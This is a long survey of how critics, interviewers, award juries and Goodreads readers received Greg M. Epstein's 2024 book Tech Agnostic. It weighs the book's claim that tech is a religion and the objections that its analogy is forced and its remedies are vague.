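# Reviews and reception of Greg M. Epstein's Tech Agnostic

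## The book's argument and its launch

*Tech Agnostic* (2024) is a nonfiction book by Greg M. Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A humanist chaplain does for atheists, agnostics and other non-religious people roughly what a priest or rabbi does for a congregation. MIT Press published the book on 29 October 2024. Its subtitle states most of the thesis, that technology has become "the World's Most Powerful Religion" and badly needs reforming. Epstein thinks the digital technology business, with its culture and promises, now fills the place in daily life that churches used to fill. He wants people to withhold their faith from it until it has earned some, though he does not ask them to give up their phones. Much of the debate among critics since then has been about whether the comparison with religion holds and how much his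 reformation would change.

Epstein has been a chaplain at Harvard since 2005. His first book, *Good Without God* (2009), was a bestseller about the ethics and beliefs of people without religion. For more than a decade he also ran the Humanist Hub, a congregation for "atheists, agnostics, and allies" that raised millions of dollars from thousands of donors and held over a thousand events. It ended around the time he joined MIT in 2018. In the introduction to *Tech Agnostic*, Epstein concludes from this that a few hundred people can hardly build an alternative to religious life when investors have put trillions of dollars into technological alternatives. The move to MIT led to an 18-month residency at TechCrunch, a news site that covers startups, where he was the first "ethicist in residence" and, according to the Harvard Chaplains' biography, *Greg Epstein*, published nearly 40 long pieces.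 For the book he interviewed almost two hundred people, including venture capitalists, gig workers, clergy and Luddite critics of technology.

### What "tech" and "religion" mean

Epstein distinguishes tech from technology. Technology is about as old as human beings, and he suggests starting its history with midwifery. Tech is recent, and so is the word, whose use rose steeply from the 1980s, when Americans began to talk about personal computers. Epstein also notes that "technology" has a plural but "tech" does not. He treats artificial intelligence as interchangeable with tech for most purposes.

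Epstein also refuses to call tech an industry because, he argues, every industry is now a tech industry. He asked the economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, how big tech is. Furman replied that tech's share of national output would leave out all the technology that General Motors and the corner store use. He suggested that Epstein do without a number and rely on the historian Mar Hicks, who had told Epstein that tech has spread into nearly every part of life. That is probably true, but it is also true of electricity, so the case for calling tech a religion has to rest on something other than its reach.

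Epstein's argument rests partly on a broad definition of religion as the combination of institutions, cultures, identities, rituals, values and beliefs through which people bind themselves together and find meaning. He also cites the Catholic theologian John Haught, who describes religions as above all ways of seeking reassurance in the face of fate, death and shame. Epstein deliberately uses a Christian-centred idea of religion, because Christianity had the power to make itself the model by which people judge everything similar. His former teacher Robert Sharf, a scholar of Buddhism at Berkeley, told him that no single test separates religions from other things.

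This definition is loose enough to cover many things besides tech. When Epstein asked people for analogies to religion, they suggested the Grateful Dead, veganism, elk hunting and South Indian cinema. He accepts that some of these may qualify, but calls them minor cults, whereas tech has billions of users who pick up its products almost every minute. His argument therefore depends largely on scale. Epstein told Shelf Awareness, in *Greg M. Epstein* (2024), that tech has more influence than all the other religions of the world combined. In the introduction, he answers "Yes" when asked whether he means all this literally or as an elaborate metaphor.

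Epstein does not present the comparison as new. Neil Postman argued in *Technopoly* (1992) that Americans had largely replaced religion with faith in technology. David Nye wrote in 1994 about the awe that bridges, skyscrapers and rockets inspired in Americans, and in 1997 David Noble traced the drive to invent back to the religious hope of human perfection. Epstein thinks he adds a narrower focus on tech and the observation that people now carry it with them all day.

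Epstein's interviewees often complained that the real religion was capitalism. In the introduction he replies that technology came first, since aqueducts and spears long predate capitalism. This does not quite meet the complaint, which was about tech, because Epstein himself distinguishes tech from technology such as aqueducts. He gave a better answer in *Tech is a religion. It needs a reformation*, an interview with The Ink (2024). He conceded that "we're just looking at capitalism", then described tech as a sect that has taken over the capitalism it came from, much as Christianity began as one small cult and took over an empire.

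### The three parts

The book begins in the Roman Empire. In 312 the Roman general Constantine had his men paint a Christian symbol on their shields before a battle outside Rome. He won, and his conversion put Christianity on course to dominate. Epstein tells this story in the language of a startup pitch, with a rebrand, a merger and a pivot, then compares it with the rise of tech from the garages of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates.

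In Part I, "Beliefs", which has two chapters, "Tech Theology" and "Doctrine", Epstein looks for tech's versions of gods, heaven and hell. He puts AI doom, the fear that advanced AI may kill everyone, under hell. One of the parallels is an actual church, Way of the Future, which he describes in an adapted excerpt, *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. The former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered it with the US tax authorities for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it in 2021, gave its remaining money, about $172,000, to a civil rights fund, and announced a revival in 2023 with what he said were a couple of thousand participants.

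Epstein expects readers to object that such people are joking or are cranks. He answers by citing Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon Transhumanist and the founder of a supplements company, who told him that he sees the Christian resurrection of the dead as the same thing as the technological "singularity", the moment when machines are supposed to transform human existence. These believers are real, but a couple of thousand of them would be a small following for the most powerful religion on earth. The book depends more on the excerpt's wider claim that secular and often very rich people in tech keep rebuilding religious stories without recognising them, because they are as afraid of death and of losing control as anyone else.

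Part II, "Practices", is more important to the argument, since Epstein has always held that what religious people do matters more than what they believe. Its chapters are "Hierarchies and Castes, or, Utopia for White Men", "Ritual" and "Apocalypse(s)", the last of which covers police surveillance technology in Detroit. Nearly all the coverage picked up his comparison of phone use to prayer. Epstein writes that a Muslim kneels to pray five times a day, while phone users genuflect hundreds of times. In *The Weird Worship of Tech That Demands Serious Questioning*, his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, he puts the average at 150 or more. His own count in the introduction is 532 in a week, or 76 a day, which is fewer than "hundreds".

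Frequency alone may not turn a habit into a ritual. Epstein told Shelf Awareness that phone use may have begun as an escape but has become a devotion, so that people feel physical discomfort without the device. That could equally describe a dependence, and Epstein himself calls the phone a pocket slot machine. The interviewer, Michelle Anya Anjirbag, said that religion unifies its members and asked what to make of one that isolates them. Epstein agreed that tech favours loneliness and connected this to the cult of the solitary founder-genius. His answer is hard to reconcile with a definition of religion as something that binds people together.

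Part III, "Beloved Community, or, the Reformation", contains "Apostates and Heretics", "Humanists" and "The Congregation", followed by a conclusion titled "Tech Agnosticism is a Humanism". Epstein draws its parallel from his training as a secular humanist rabbi, when his teachers asked who counts as a Jew. They decided that belief was not necessary, and that a Jew is someone who identifies with the history and fate of the Jewish people and says "we" when talking about them. Similarly, a tech humanist may reject every doctrine of Silicon Valley and still say "we" about the technological society everyone now lives in. This comparison helps explain why Epstein wants to reform the tech religion rather than leave it. He sees no realistic way to opt out, and he admits that he does not know what would replace the tech religion if people destroyed it.

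### Why an agnostic

Epstein describes himself as a professional atheist but "merely an agnostic" about tech, because he thinks some technologies surely deserve belief and tech may one day justify more of it. He writes that he could hardly be against technology without being against humanity, and that he would be a hypocrite to try, since he has six social media accounts and an electric car with eleven cameras.

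An interviewer for Publishers Weekly pointed out that the book takes a strong stand, though an agnostic is supposed to be someone who cannot decide. Epstein said he had thought so too, until he met Lesley Hazleton, who has written a book in praise of agnosticism and enjoys not knowing. In the Next Big Idea Club summary, he argues that in an age when machines give confident-sounding answers, it is honourable to admit that one has no answer, and that patient doubt may lead to better answers.

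Tech agnostics use the tools but don't believe in salvation by social media, cryptocurrency or AI until there is evidence for it. But Epstein has a settled view of where technology belongs. He told Overly (2024), in *5 questions for Harvard's humanist chaplain Greg Epstein*, that tech should go back to "the role of tool rather than god".

### The launch

In most of the coverage from the book's first weeks, Epstein explained his argument himself. Fewer pieces were reviews that assessed it. This matters for gauging the book's reception because an interview shows that an editor found the thesis interesting but gives little evidence of whether it is right.

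The question-and-answer interviews began with Shelf Awareness, a newsletter for the book trade, in July 2024. Politico followed on 18 October with a newsletter item by Steven Overly and a companion podcast. Only the first question there drew out the book's thesis directly. The others asked for an overhyped technology (AI, Epstein said), an influential book, a policy and a surprise. The Ink published its interview on 29 October, the day the book came out. Its interviewer asked how the religious frame helps understanding and whether it might also hinder it, and Epstein answered only the first part. The Ink was a friendly venue, since it is the newsletter of Anand Giridharadas, whose *Winners Take All* was the influential book Epstein had named to Politico.

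Publishers Weekly is known for its trade reviews, but its piece on the book was also an interview. Epstein told the magazine that the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for acting immediately to bring trillions of future digital beings into existence, as if failing to do so were murder. Bostrom's 2003 essay on the subject, "Astronomical Waste", does measure the harm of delay in lost future lives, but it concludes that safety should come before speed. The interviewer moved on to the next question without challenging Epstein's account, as a reviewer with the essay at hand might have done.

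Two newspapers gave their own writers more room. Andrew Anthony interviewed Epstein for the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper at the time, under the headline "Our bowed interactions with our phones look like worship". At the Boston Globe, Christine Mehta wrote an article around a conversation with him. The passage MIT News quotes from it keeps some distance from Epstein's argument, though it still reports what he thinks. Mehta observes that he is far from the first to declare a secular phenomenon a religion and that the list grows every year, then gives his reply about middling cults.

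Epstein himself wrote other items, including the online excerpt and the Next Big Idea Club summary. Fast Company ran his key insights, and Nautilus lists his article "Is Technology Worthy of Our Faith?" on its page *Greg M. Epstein*.

On the book's sales page, under the heading "Praise", Penguin Random House prints assessments from Kirkus Reviews and The Economist alongside sentences that introduced interviews in Politico, the Observer and The Ink. The Politico extract consists almost entirely of Epstein's own claims, including "We need a reformation". Reviewers were more divided. Kirkus was warm, while The Arts Fuse's review accepted the book's diagnosis but called its solutions "bland, vague, and toothless".

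### Awards

*Tech Agnostic* won its main prize, the 2024 award for Big Ideas and New Perspectives, from Porchlight, a bookseller that runs annual awards for business books. Porchlight chose eight winners, one for each category, from a longlist of 40. Jasmine Gonzalez, Porchlight's managing editor and one of the jurors, had explained why the book was among the category's five contenders in *The Best Big Ideas & New Perspectives Books of 2024*.

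Her theme for the category was loneliness. The other four books were about the interesting life, boys' friendships, community design and the effects of a warming climate, and she read all five for what they said about human relationships. She recounts Epstein's religious parallels with approval, including founders as a priestly class and Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk as prophets. But she mostly takes from the book his observation that tech matters less to people who feel connected to one another, and that it fills a gap where connection is missing. She tests this against her own life. During the pandemic, her friends from an improv comedy group kept going through a group chat and weekly films over Zoom, and she credits the way they treated each other rather than the software.

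A reader could agree with that judgment and still doubt that tech is a religion. Porchlight announced the award with an excerpt from *Tech Agnostic*. In its introduction to the excerpt, Porchlight called tech's power over civilisation "indisputable" but left Epstein to answer the question "can it really be considered a religion?"

The book also won a 2024 book award from the Artificiality Institute. In March 2025, Epstein spent an hour on the institute's podcast, *Stay Human*, discussing prophets, sacred texts and digital congregations. The episode note, *Greg Epstein* (2025), mentions the award.

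## Three critics on the religion analogy: Kirkus, Charles Barbour and Preston Gralla

Kirkus Reviews (2024) posted its review of *Tech Agnostic* on 2 August, almost three months before the book came out. Kirkus is an American magazine whose short advance reviews help booksellers and librarians decide what to order. Its anonymous reviewer spent most of one paragraph on summary, then concluded that the ideas were "interesting" but that Epstein's case was "not really persuasive". The reviewer found many of his connections "tenuous" and some of his detours distracting, but welcomed his call for people to put their screens aside and make real contact with one another.

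Kirkus sums up the book in one line, printed above and below its review, as "wide-ranging, provocative, and energetic". Penguin Random House, which distributes the book for MIT Press, quotes only this line from Kirkus on its sales page. Such trimming is routine in the book trade, but it makes an unconvinced review look warm. The same page quotes The Economist's reviewer, who called Epstein's observations "intriguing and perceptive" and thought him at his best when he brings religious scholarship to tech.

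### Which connections are tenuous

Kirkus gave no examples of tenuous connections, but it is easy to find some that do little to show that tech is a religion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once wrote that "abundance is our birthright". In *Salvation, Abundance, Apocalypse*, an interview with Justin Hendrix (2024) for the technology policy site Tech Policy Press, Epstein said this echoed "be fruitful and multiply". In Genesis those words are about having children, whereas Altman presumably meant prosperity. In the book's introduction, Epstein also jokes that a smart doorbell tells people they have achieved "fulfillment" when an Amazon package arrives.

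Other connections are much stronger because they rest on what people believe about death and creation rather than on a play on words. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines within a couple of decades and so stop dying, and he has said that this will make life meaningful. Epstein asked him whether life had not been meaningful until now. After some thought, Kurzweil conceded that it had perhaps been "somewhat meaningful". The introduction also describes the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich's fieldwork, begun in 1993 at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, among scientists who were trying to create artificial life in computers. One of them told Helmreich that science played the role of religion in his life, since he looked to it for ultimate answers. Many thought of themselves as gods of their simulated worlds.

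Kirkus's complaint seems fair about many of the parallels, but not all. The good examples, however, mostly concern a small group of scientists and entrepreneurs, while Epstein's thesis is about everyone who owns a phone.

Epstein did worry about overdoing the comparison. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"* (21 November 2024), he described reading the posts of Michael Saylor, a Bitcoin promoter who writes things like "Bitcoin is truth". Epstein then called Steven Hassan, an authority on cults, and asked whether he was exaggerating and had become "a religion metaphor maximalist". By Epstein's account, Hassan thought the comparison had a good deal of merit, and that much of Silicon Valley tech is grandiose and useful for manipulating people. The check was sensible, but Hassan's expertise is in manipulation, and a business can manipulate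 its customers without being a religion.

### Literal and metaphorical

In the Hendrix interview, recorded on 8 November 2024, Epstein again asked whether he meant the comparison literally or as a metaphor, and again answered that he meant both. He added that tech is not a religion in the sense that Anthony Levandowski's registered church for worshipping AI is one, a qualification his one-word answer in the introduction did not include. He was asking listeners to "take a ride with me" and look at tech as a religion, to see whether they understood its role in their lives better.

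Kirkus had published its review three months earlier, but Epstein did not mention it, and the reviews by Charles Barbour and Preston Gralla had not yet appeared. He was anticipating objections he had often heard while researching the book.

Epstein makes two claims that need different support. The first is that comparing tech to religion is a useful way of looking at it. That only requires the comparison to help people notice things they would otherwise miss, so a few forced parallels do little harm. He also writes in the introduction that tech really is the dominant religion of the age, and to support that he needs to show more than similarities. Epstein tends to assert that tech is a religion and then, when he expects resistance, to defend the comparison as useful. He concedes in the introduction that it is not "a perfect one" and argues that nobody has a better concept for what technology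 does to the world.

Epstein's best argument for the comparison is practical. He told the Center for Humane Technology that people have "real tools for being skeptical of religion", and this includes religious people. A devout Christian disbelieves most of the claims of other faiths, and could be just as skeptical of a startup founder's predictions. This seems right, and it would still hold if tech were only somewhat like a religion.

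### Barbour on capitalism's moral story

A philosopher at Western Sydney University made a more developed version of the criticism. Charles Barbour, in *Technology will never be a god*, a review that he wrote for The Conversation and that his university republished on 6 January 2025, accepted that the comparison has "heuristic value". By this he meant that it is useful for thinking with, whether or not it is true. He agreed that the culture around smartphones and algorithms now shapes how people understand themselves and their place in the universe. (He also called Epstein a former chaplain, which was a mistake.)

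But Barbour eventually found the comparison "a little forced". He thought Epstein began grasping at any connection between tech and religion, until the central argument disappeared and only "a string of possible affinities" remained. Some Goodreads reviewers had the same reaction. One wrote in December 2024 that she shared Epstein's dislike of Silicon Valley culture but could not follow the leap to religion. Another, in March 2025, called it "an enormous stretch". A third, in April 2025, came to the book deeply sympathetic to its subject but decided that the parallels showed only that "humans do human stuff".

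That last remark points to a gap in the argument. Armies, universities and political parties also have hierarchies, ceremonies, heretics and stories about a better future. Listing such features cannot show that tech is a religion unless some of them are rare outside religion. Promises of eternal life would qualify, and the worship of a machine god might, but frequent phone checking probably would not.

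Barbour's main objection is historical. He took Epstein to be suggesting that Silicon Valley is the first form of capitalism to present itself as an ethical or spiritual project, and replied that this is "not at all true". His first example is *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce, an idea that Montesquieu and other eighteenth-century writers helped to spread. They held that trade improves a society's morals as well as its wealth. It makes people milder and more peaceful, they thought, because someone who is calculating his interests is less likely to be carried away by his passions.

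Barbour's second example is Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the image for how people who pursue their own gain can unintentionally serve the public good. Barbour calls it a secular version of Providence, the Christian belief that God steers events towards good ends. Smith's text supports this reading. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith uses the invisible hand to explain how the spending of the rich feeds the poor, and in the next sentence he says that Providence did not forget those who own no land. Barbour adds that the founders of neoliberalism, the twentieth-century movement for free markets, also saw their project as moral.

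Epstein's introduction is more careful than Barbour's summary of it. Epstein writes that tech often presents moral messages as an integral part of what it is selling, and cites Google's "don't be evil" and Mark Zuckerberg's promise to "give everyone a voice". He could say this without believing that tech did it first. But Barbour also quotes a passage in which Epstein contrasts tech with an "ordinary 'industry'", whose story can be told through profits and sales figures. That contrast only works if ordinary industries had no moral story of their own, and Barbour's examples suggest that they had one for centuries.

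### "Tech ate capitalism"

Epstein has answered a closely related complaint, that the real religion is capitalism and tech is just its latest form. He had already told The Ink that tech was a sect that had taken over capitalism, and in November he told the Center for Humane Technology more briefly that "Tech ate capitalism". He said it had swallowed capitalism's symbols whole, like a boa constrictor, leaving only tech capitalism. He told Hendrix much the same, again citing as evidence that every industry is now a tech industry, even basket weaving, which he had considered an exception until an interviewer told him otherwise.

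This proves less than he thinks. A basket weaver who sells through a website depends on tech companies and probably resents their fees. But she may still be in business for the same reasons basket weavers always were, and she can use the website without believing in the singularity.

The answer also fails to address Barbour's point about where the religious element came from. In both November interviews Epstein was asked, or asked himself, what tech has in place of the cross or the Star of David. He named the "hockey stick" graph, a line that runs flat and then shoots upwards, as every startup hopes its growth will, and the invisible hand of the market. About six weeks later, Barbour used the invisible hand as evidence against him. If one of the tech religion's two chief symbols dates from the eighteenth century, tech inherited a good part of its religion from capitalism. Epstein's claim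 about which swallowed the other concerns which is more powerful now, and Barbour could accept it without changing his mind about the history.

Epstein's parallel with Constantine would be a better reply if he could say how tech has changed what capitalists believe, as Christianity changed what Romans believed. In *Is tech a religion?*, an episode of the podcast Untangled, Charley (2025) took up a useful version of this question, asking what the idea of tech as a religion lets people see that the idea of capitalism as a religion does not. One plausible answer is the belief that machines will bring about an end of history. Eighteenth-century defenders of trade promised gentler manners and more wealth, but they did not promise to abolish death or expect the market to become a conscious being that might kill everyone. However, few of tech's billions of users hold such beliefs, and Epstein needs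 those billions to show that tech is the most powerful religion in the world. He has evidence that tech has a distinctive creed and an enormous following, but much less evidence that its followers share that creed.

Harvey Cox of Harvard Divinity School also defends the rival thesis. In 1997 he and the theologian Anne Foerst wrote an early paper on religion and technology, which Epstein praises for its foresight. Foerst later told Epstein that she did not dispute that tech is a religion, but did not think it "a particularly satisfying" one. Cox, however, went on to write *The Market as God* (2016), which treats the market as the deity and is the subject of Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*. Cox had considered both technology and the market, which does not prove him right but suggests that the complaint Epstein kept hearing from his interviewees deserved a full reply.

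Epstein writes in the introduction that the capitalism objection is "certainly true in some ways" and promises to explore it in depth in chapter 1. The sympathetic Goodreads reader of April 2025 was irked that this was, in their view, "never really done". Epstein told Hendrix that he discusses the invisible hand in that chapter, but the reader, who was looking for an answer and wanted to be convinced, did not recognise one. In March 2026 another reader, who liked the book more, also noticed that several of Epstein's promises to return to a question "never quite arrive".

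### Who is in the book

Barbour's last criticism is of Epstein's choice of interviewees. Much of the book consists of interviews with leading figures in industry and universities, and Barbour credits Harvard and MIT with giving Epstein access to them. Yet about halfway through, Epstein asks how many traumatised content moderators in Manila, lithium miners in the Congo and Chinese factory workers there are for every executive who benefits from AI. He later writes that tech needs close-up studies of the people it treats as "extras". Barbour calls these excellent questions and thinks Epstein should have put them to himself.

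This is partly unfair, because Epstein lists gig workers, labour activists and social workers among his interviewees, as well as chief executives. He spent two days in Detroit with Chris Gilliard, a privacy researcher who showed him how thousands of police-linked cameras monitor the city's residents. He also told Hendrix that most of the people he found wisest were women, people of colour or both, and that tech had caused several of them real suffering.

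However, the people he named to Hendrix, such as Gilliard and the law professor Veena Dubal, are mostly researchers and advocates. They can speak about the people tech harms, sometimes from experience, but his list of interviewees mentions no content moderators, miners or factory workers. One Goodreads reader complained in May 2025 that the book has "not a single mention of Congo". She was wrong, as Barbour's quotation shows, but her mistake suggests that the mention is easy to forget. Barbour's criticism holds for the workers at the far end of the supply chain, whom Epstein himself chose as examples.

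### Gralla on the remedies

Preston Gralla, a journalist and fiction writer, reviewed the book for The Arts Fuse, an online arts magazine in Boston. The review is undated but almost certainly appeared in 2025, because Gralla credits Epstein with more than 20 years at Harvard, where he started in 2005, and a reader commented on the review on 2 October 2025.

Gralla is much kinder to the comparison than Kirkus or Barbour. He starts by calling it a cliché that technology is our new religion, then praises Epstein for showing how true it is. His favourite example is the chapter on hierarchies, where Epstein reports that more than 83% of tech executives are white, 80% are men, and white men control 93% of venture capital. These striking figures are evidence of exclusion, but a critic of banking could use similar ones without mentioning religion.

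Gralla loses patience with Epstein's solutions, which he calls "bland, vague, and toothless". Epstein recommends flattening the hierarchies of tech companies but does not explain how, and he urges readers to "Be a human in a tech-first world". Gralla compares this advice to the hope of Catholics in the 1960s that guitars at mass would help reform their church. The guitars, he writes, did nothing to get women into the priesthood or to stop the church from protecting priests who raped children. He considers Epstein's proposals just as feeble: "Because tech isn't a religion. It's a hard-nosed business." He argues that only strict regulation and determined prosecutors can restrain it.

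Gralla's views that the diagnosis is "on target" and that tech isn't a religion seem to conflict, because the diagnosis was that tech is a religion. He also writes that Epstein works through the ways in which tech "meets the definition" of a traditional religion. On 3 October, replying to the reader's comment, he wrote that the book is right about how "we treat technology in ways that we traditionally treat religions". On this reading, the devotion belongs to the users, and the companies that profit from it are ordinary businesses. The two views are then consistent, because Gralla accepts Epstein's metaphor and rejects his literal claim, which is close to Barbour's conclusion.

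The contrast between a religion and a business is still too sharp. In *The Divine Economy* (2024), the economist Paul Seabright argues that religions are businesses that compete for followers, money and power. He calls them "platforms", meaning businesses that help people form relationships, a definition that also fits Facebook. If Seabright is right, tech could be a hard-nosed business and still be a religion.

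Gralla's own example also undercuts his argument. By his account, gentle reform from within failed in the Catholic Church, which is certainly a religion, so the weakness of gentle reform cannot be due to tech's not being one. His complaint about the remedies is stronger without that premise, since powerful institutions of any sort rarely give up power because someone asks them to be more humane.

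At the end of his interview with Hendrix, almost eleven months before that first comment on Gralla's review, Epstein called for "real regulations" and the "real breaking up" of the biggest powers in tech. That is very nearly Gralla's own programme, but it was one sentence in a long conversation and did not become Epstein's usual message. Less than two weeks later he told the Center for Humane Technology that the urgent task was "to do the work on us", and that the real solutions lay in better human relationships. In December, when asked for a succinct definition of a tech agnostic on SuperDataScience's *Tech is Our New Religion And It Needs Reformation* (2024), he described someone who sees technology as a tool, takes pride in admitting what nobody knows, wants flatter hierarchies and puts human connection first. A person could hold all these attitudes without supporting any legislation.

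Gralla was therefore right about the book's emphasis, and readers on Goodreads had already made the same complaint. One found "little in the way of prescription" in December 2024, and another joked in July 2025 that ideas for reform made up 1% of the book. Gralla does not name a law, a regulator or an offence to prosecute either, although his short review has less room for them than a 368-page book.

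Whether tech is called a religion or a business has a practical consequence that Gralla could have used in his argument. The US Constitution limits what the government may do to a religion far more than what it may do to a company, so anyone who wants prosecutors to act against tech has a reason to keep calling it a business.

Cox closed *The Market as God* with proposals to make the market less hierarchical, more plural and more democratic. Kenneth Surin, a contributor to the Syndicate symposium, thought these a good place to start but expected them to fail because no organised movement against capitalism exists to carry them out. Epstein has the same problem. Barbour describes his reformers as a loose cluster of people in "responsible" and "ethical" tech who Epstein hopes will somehow form a congregation, and it is unclear what would make a company listen to them.

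The Presbyterian Outlook, a church magazine, was milder, and Penguin Random House quotes its suggestion that Epstein may be a Luther for the digital age. But Luther also had political support. The Elector of Saxony hid him in a castle when the emperor declared him an outlaw, and several German princes were willing to turn his ideas into law.

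## A church magazine, two educators and Goodreads readers

Mike Goodwin reviewed the book for The Presbyterian Outlook in December 2024. He thought some readers might find Epstein's closing "tech agnostic manifesto" insufficient, but wrote that if the alternative was the culture's "current resignation and indifference", Epstein might well be a Luther for this century. Penguin Random House prints only the half of his sentence that compares Epstein to Luther, so a modest defence of the manifesto reads as plain praise.

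The comparison with Luther is also less flattering than it sounds because, as the blogger Paulo Pinto (2026) points out in *A Sermon Without a Congregation*, Luther's Reformation lasted more than a century, set off wars that killed millions and soon escaped anyone's control. Epstein wants something gentler. By Pinto's account, his models are Martin Luther King Jr. and Rabbis for Human Rights, an Israeli group, because they believed in their institutions and pushed hard to change them from within. King suits Epstein's purpose better than Luther does, but King also led boycotts and marches that helped to force civil rights laws through Congress, and neither Goodwin nor Pinto describes anything comparable in Epstein's programme.

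### Religious readers

Goodwin considered *Tech Agnostic* a scholarly work, mainly for academics in religion and technology, but thought church leaders would be particularly interested in its account of tech's theology and doctrines, which he found the most substantial part. He drew from the book the moral argument that tech's promises of human progress give it a "religious veneer", which gives it permission to exploit already marginalised people and worsen inequality. He listed police surveillance and Uber's treatment of its drivers among the abuses that tech's myths help to explain away.

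This is a plausible account of how grand promises do harm, since a company that claims to be saving humanity can dismiss the harm to underpaid drivers as minor. Nationalists and revolutionaries have made similar excuses, so the argument holds even if tech is not a religion. But church leaders may recognise the pattern sooner than other people because churches have made such excuses too.

Goodwin warned that the book would disappoint readers who hoped it would shame them into putting down their phones. He says little about God for a reviewer in a church magazine. Christians call it idolatry to give something else the devotion they owe to God. Goodwin could have used that word about tech, but he was troubled by injustice instead.

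A reader on the book review site Goodreads came closer to the traditional worry in March 2026, writing that the average person spends hundreds or perhaps thousands of times more hours on the phone than praying or reading scripture. If time is the clearest measure of devotion, believers may in practice trust their technology more than their God. But time is a poor measure of devotion, since most people also work far more than they pray without worshipping their employers. A Christian could still reasonably worry that a phone can crowd out prayer, even if it isn't a god.

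A Portuguese reader gave a better example in November 2025. A phone rings during mass, and its owner answers to say they can't talk because they are at mass. The owner has two competing obligations and puts the phone first, which is better evidence of devotion than a count of hours. The same reader considered tech agnosticism a balanced alternative to Luddism and healthy for every believer.

Epstein told Publishers Weekly that he was not crusading against belief in God. He said he would rather see Silicon Valley's rising leaders talk with people who sincerely preach that God is love than adopt a "gospel of optimization". One Goodreads reader nevertheless called the book a hit job, full of Epstein's self-congratulation about his atheism.

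The most theological defence of Epstein's thesis is a Goodreads review from July 2024, three months before the book's publication, by someone who discloses being his colleague. It starts from the theologian Paul Tillich's definition of faith as the state of being ultimately concerned about something. A person can be ultimately concerned about money, family or a sports team, so the reviewer says Tillich defined religious faith more narrowly, as ultimate concern "with the ultimate". This is stricter than Epstein's own definition and would probably exclude interests such as elk hunting and the Grateful Dead.

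The reviewer thinks tech passes the test, but the evidence in the review is the grandiosity of certain tech leaders, who look forward to colonising the stars or fear that an AI will doom everyone. Ordinary users, such as someone checking a phone for messages from the school, are not obviously concerned with the ultimate.

### Graeff and Ashby

Erhardt Graeff, who teaches at Olin College of Engineering in Massachusetts, gave the book three stars out of five in *Tech Agnostic book review*, which he posted on his own site and on Goodreads in August 2025. He found the religious lens useful because scholars like him tend to describe technology as a culture or a "sociotechnical system" (machines together with the people and institutions around them), and so often miss the importance of belief. He argued that people hold irrational views about tech not just because hucksters have deceived them,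 but also because they belong to complex systems of values that outlive whoever started them.

The distinction matters in practice because exposing a fraud should change the minds of people who were merely tricked, but believers tend to carry on. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its founder went to prison, many people kept their faith in Bitcoin. That is easier to explain if Bitcoin was a creed for them, though some would say they kept it because it was a good investment.

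Graeff also accepted Epstein's defence of the word "agnostic". He wrote that he would call himself a tech agnostic among fellow readers because his mixed feelings are a choice earned through several waves of optimism and pessimism, not "a cop out".

But Graeff learned nothing new about tech's ethical pitfalls, and he thought an essay could have made the main argument. He already knew the subject well, having had ties to Harvard and MIT while Epstein was a chaplain there and followed the tech industry critically for years. He is also friends with some of the interviewees. Still, if Goodwin is right that the book is mainly for academics in religion and technology, many of its intended readers will know as much as Graeff does. Another Goodreads reader, who writes about digital habits and admired the book, worried that it might be preaching to the choir. Graeff hoped it would get "technology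 navel-gazers" to think about the history of religion, which is probably the subject they can learn most about from it.

Phillip Ashby went further than Graeff and applied the comparison to schools. His eight-page review appeared on 28 May 2026 in the *Journal of Technology Education*, which Virginia Tech publishes. Technology education is the American school subject that grew out of woodwork and metalwork classes, and its teachers have to use whatever equipment and software their schools buy. Ashby argues that schools adopt technology in the religious patterns Epstein describes, and that their decisions can directly affect whether these teachers can do their jobs.

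Ashby accepts the thesis almost without reservation, writing that tech functions like a religion "in every meaningful sense of the word". He describes the book as drawn from Epstein's connections with the educated elite, venture capitalists and Ivy League colleagues. Barbour makes a similar point about the interviewees as a complaint, but Ashby does not mean it as a criticism. He singles out Ellen Pao, a former technology investor now at the diversity group Project Include, and Javon, a former student of Epstein's, whose personal perspective he found among the most revealing.

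Schools are a good test of the idea because they buy technology for other people and could ask for evidence first. A school board that orders tablets for every pupil because it believes tablets are the future, and never checks whether anyone learns more, is acting on something like faith. It may also be copying the neighbouring district or spending a grant before it expires. One way to tell faith from these other motives is to look at what schools do when a purchase disappoints them.

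The Los Angeles school district's iPad plan offers some evidence for each side. In 2013 the district began the plan, costing more than a billion dollars, to give every pupil an iPad. It dropped the plan within about two years and asked Apple for money back, as a dissatisfied customer would. But it kept buying other devices, so Ashby could reply that it still had faith in technology after losing faith in one product.

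### The Goodreads ratings

By March 2026, 147 people had rated *Tech Agnostic* on Goodreads. Of these, 25 gave it five stars, 55 gave it four, 43 three, 18 two and 6 one, for a mean of about 3.5. This is lukewarm for a site where many books average close to 4, though more than half of the raters gave it at least four stars. About 3,000 people had marked it as a book they wanted to read.

Goodreads also listed 40 written reviews. Among 28 of them, 12 are broadly favourable, eight are hostile, and the rest are mixed or only quote the book. The most common complaint, made in 11 reviews, is that the book is too long, repetitive or padded. Six object to the way Epstein talks about himself, and three of those mention Harvard. Four reject the comparison with religion or see no point in it, and three want more remedies. Some reviewers make several of these complaints, and three say they stopped reading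 before the end.

These numbers are small, the reviewers chose to take part, and one of the warmest reviews is by a colleague of Epstein's. Sorting reviews into favourable and hostile also takes some judgement. Still, the Goodreads readers and the critics seem to have had different main complaints. Kirkus and Barbour mainly doubted that the comparison holds, whereas the Goodreads readers who disliked the book were more often tired of it than unconvinced by it.

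### Length, Harvard and politics

Other readers, like Graeff, wanted something shorter. A European reader thought an interview or the introduction would be enough. The July 2025 reader whose mock breakdown of the book put ideas for reform at 1% put proving that the sources are qualified at 20%, quoting them at 25% and Epstein's anecdotes about himself at 45%. This reader advised people to read the last couple of pages in a bookshop and walk away. Others complained about drawn-out accounts of people's credentials and about screenshots of tweets that the text had already described.

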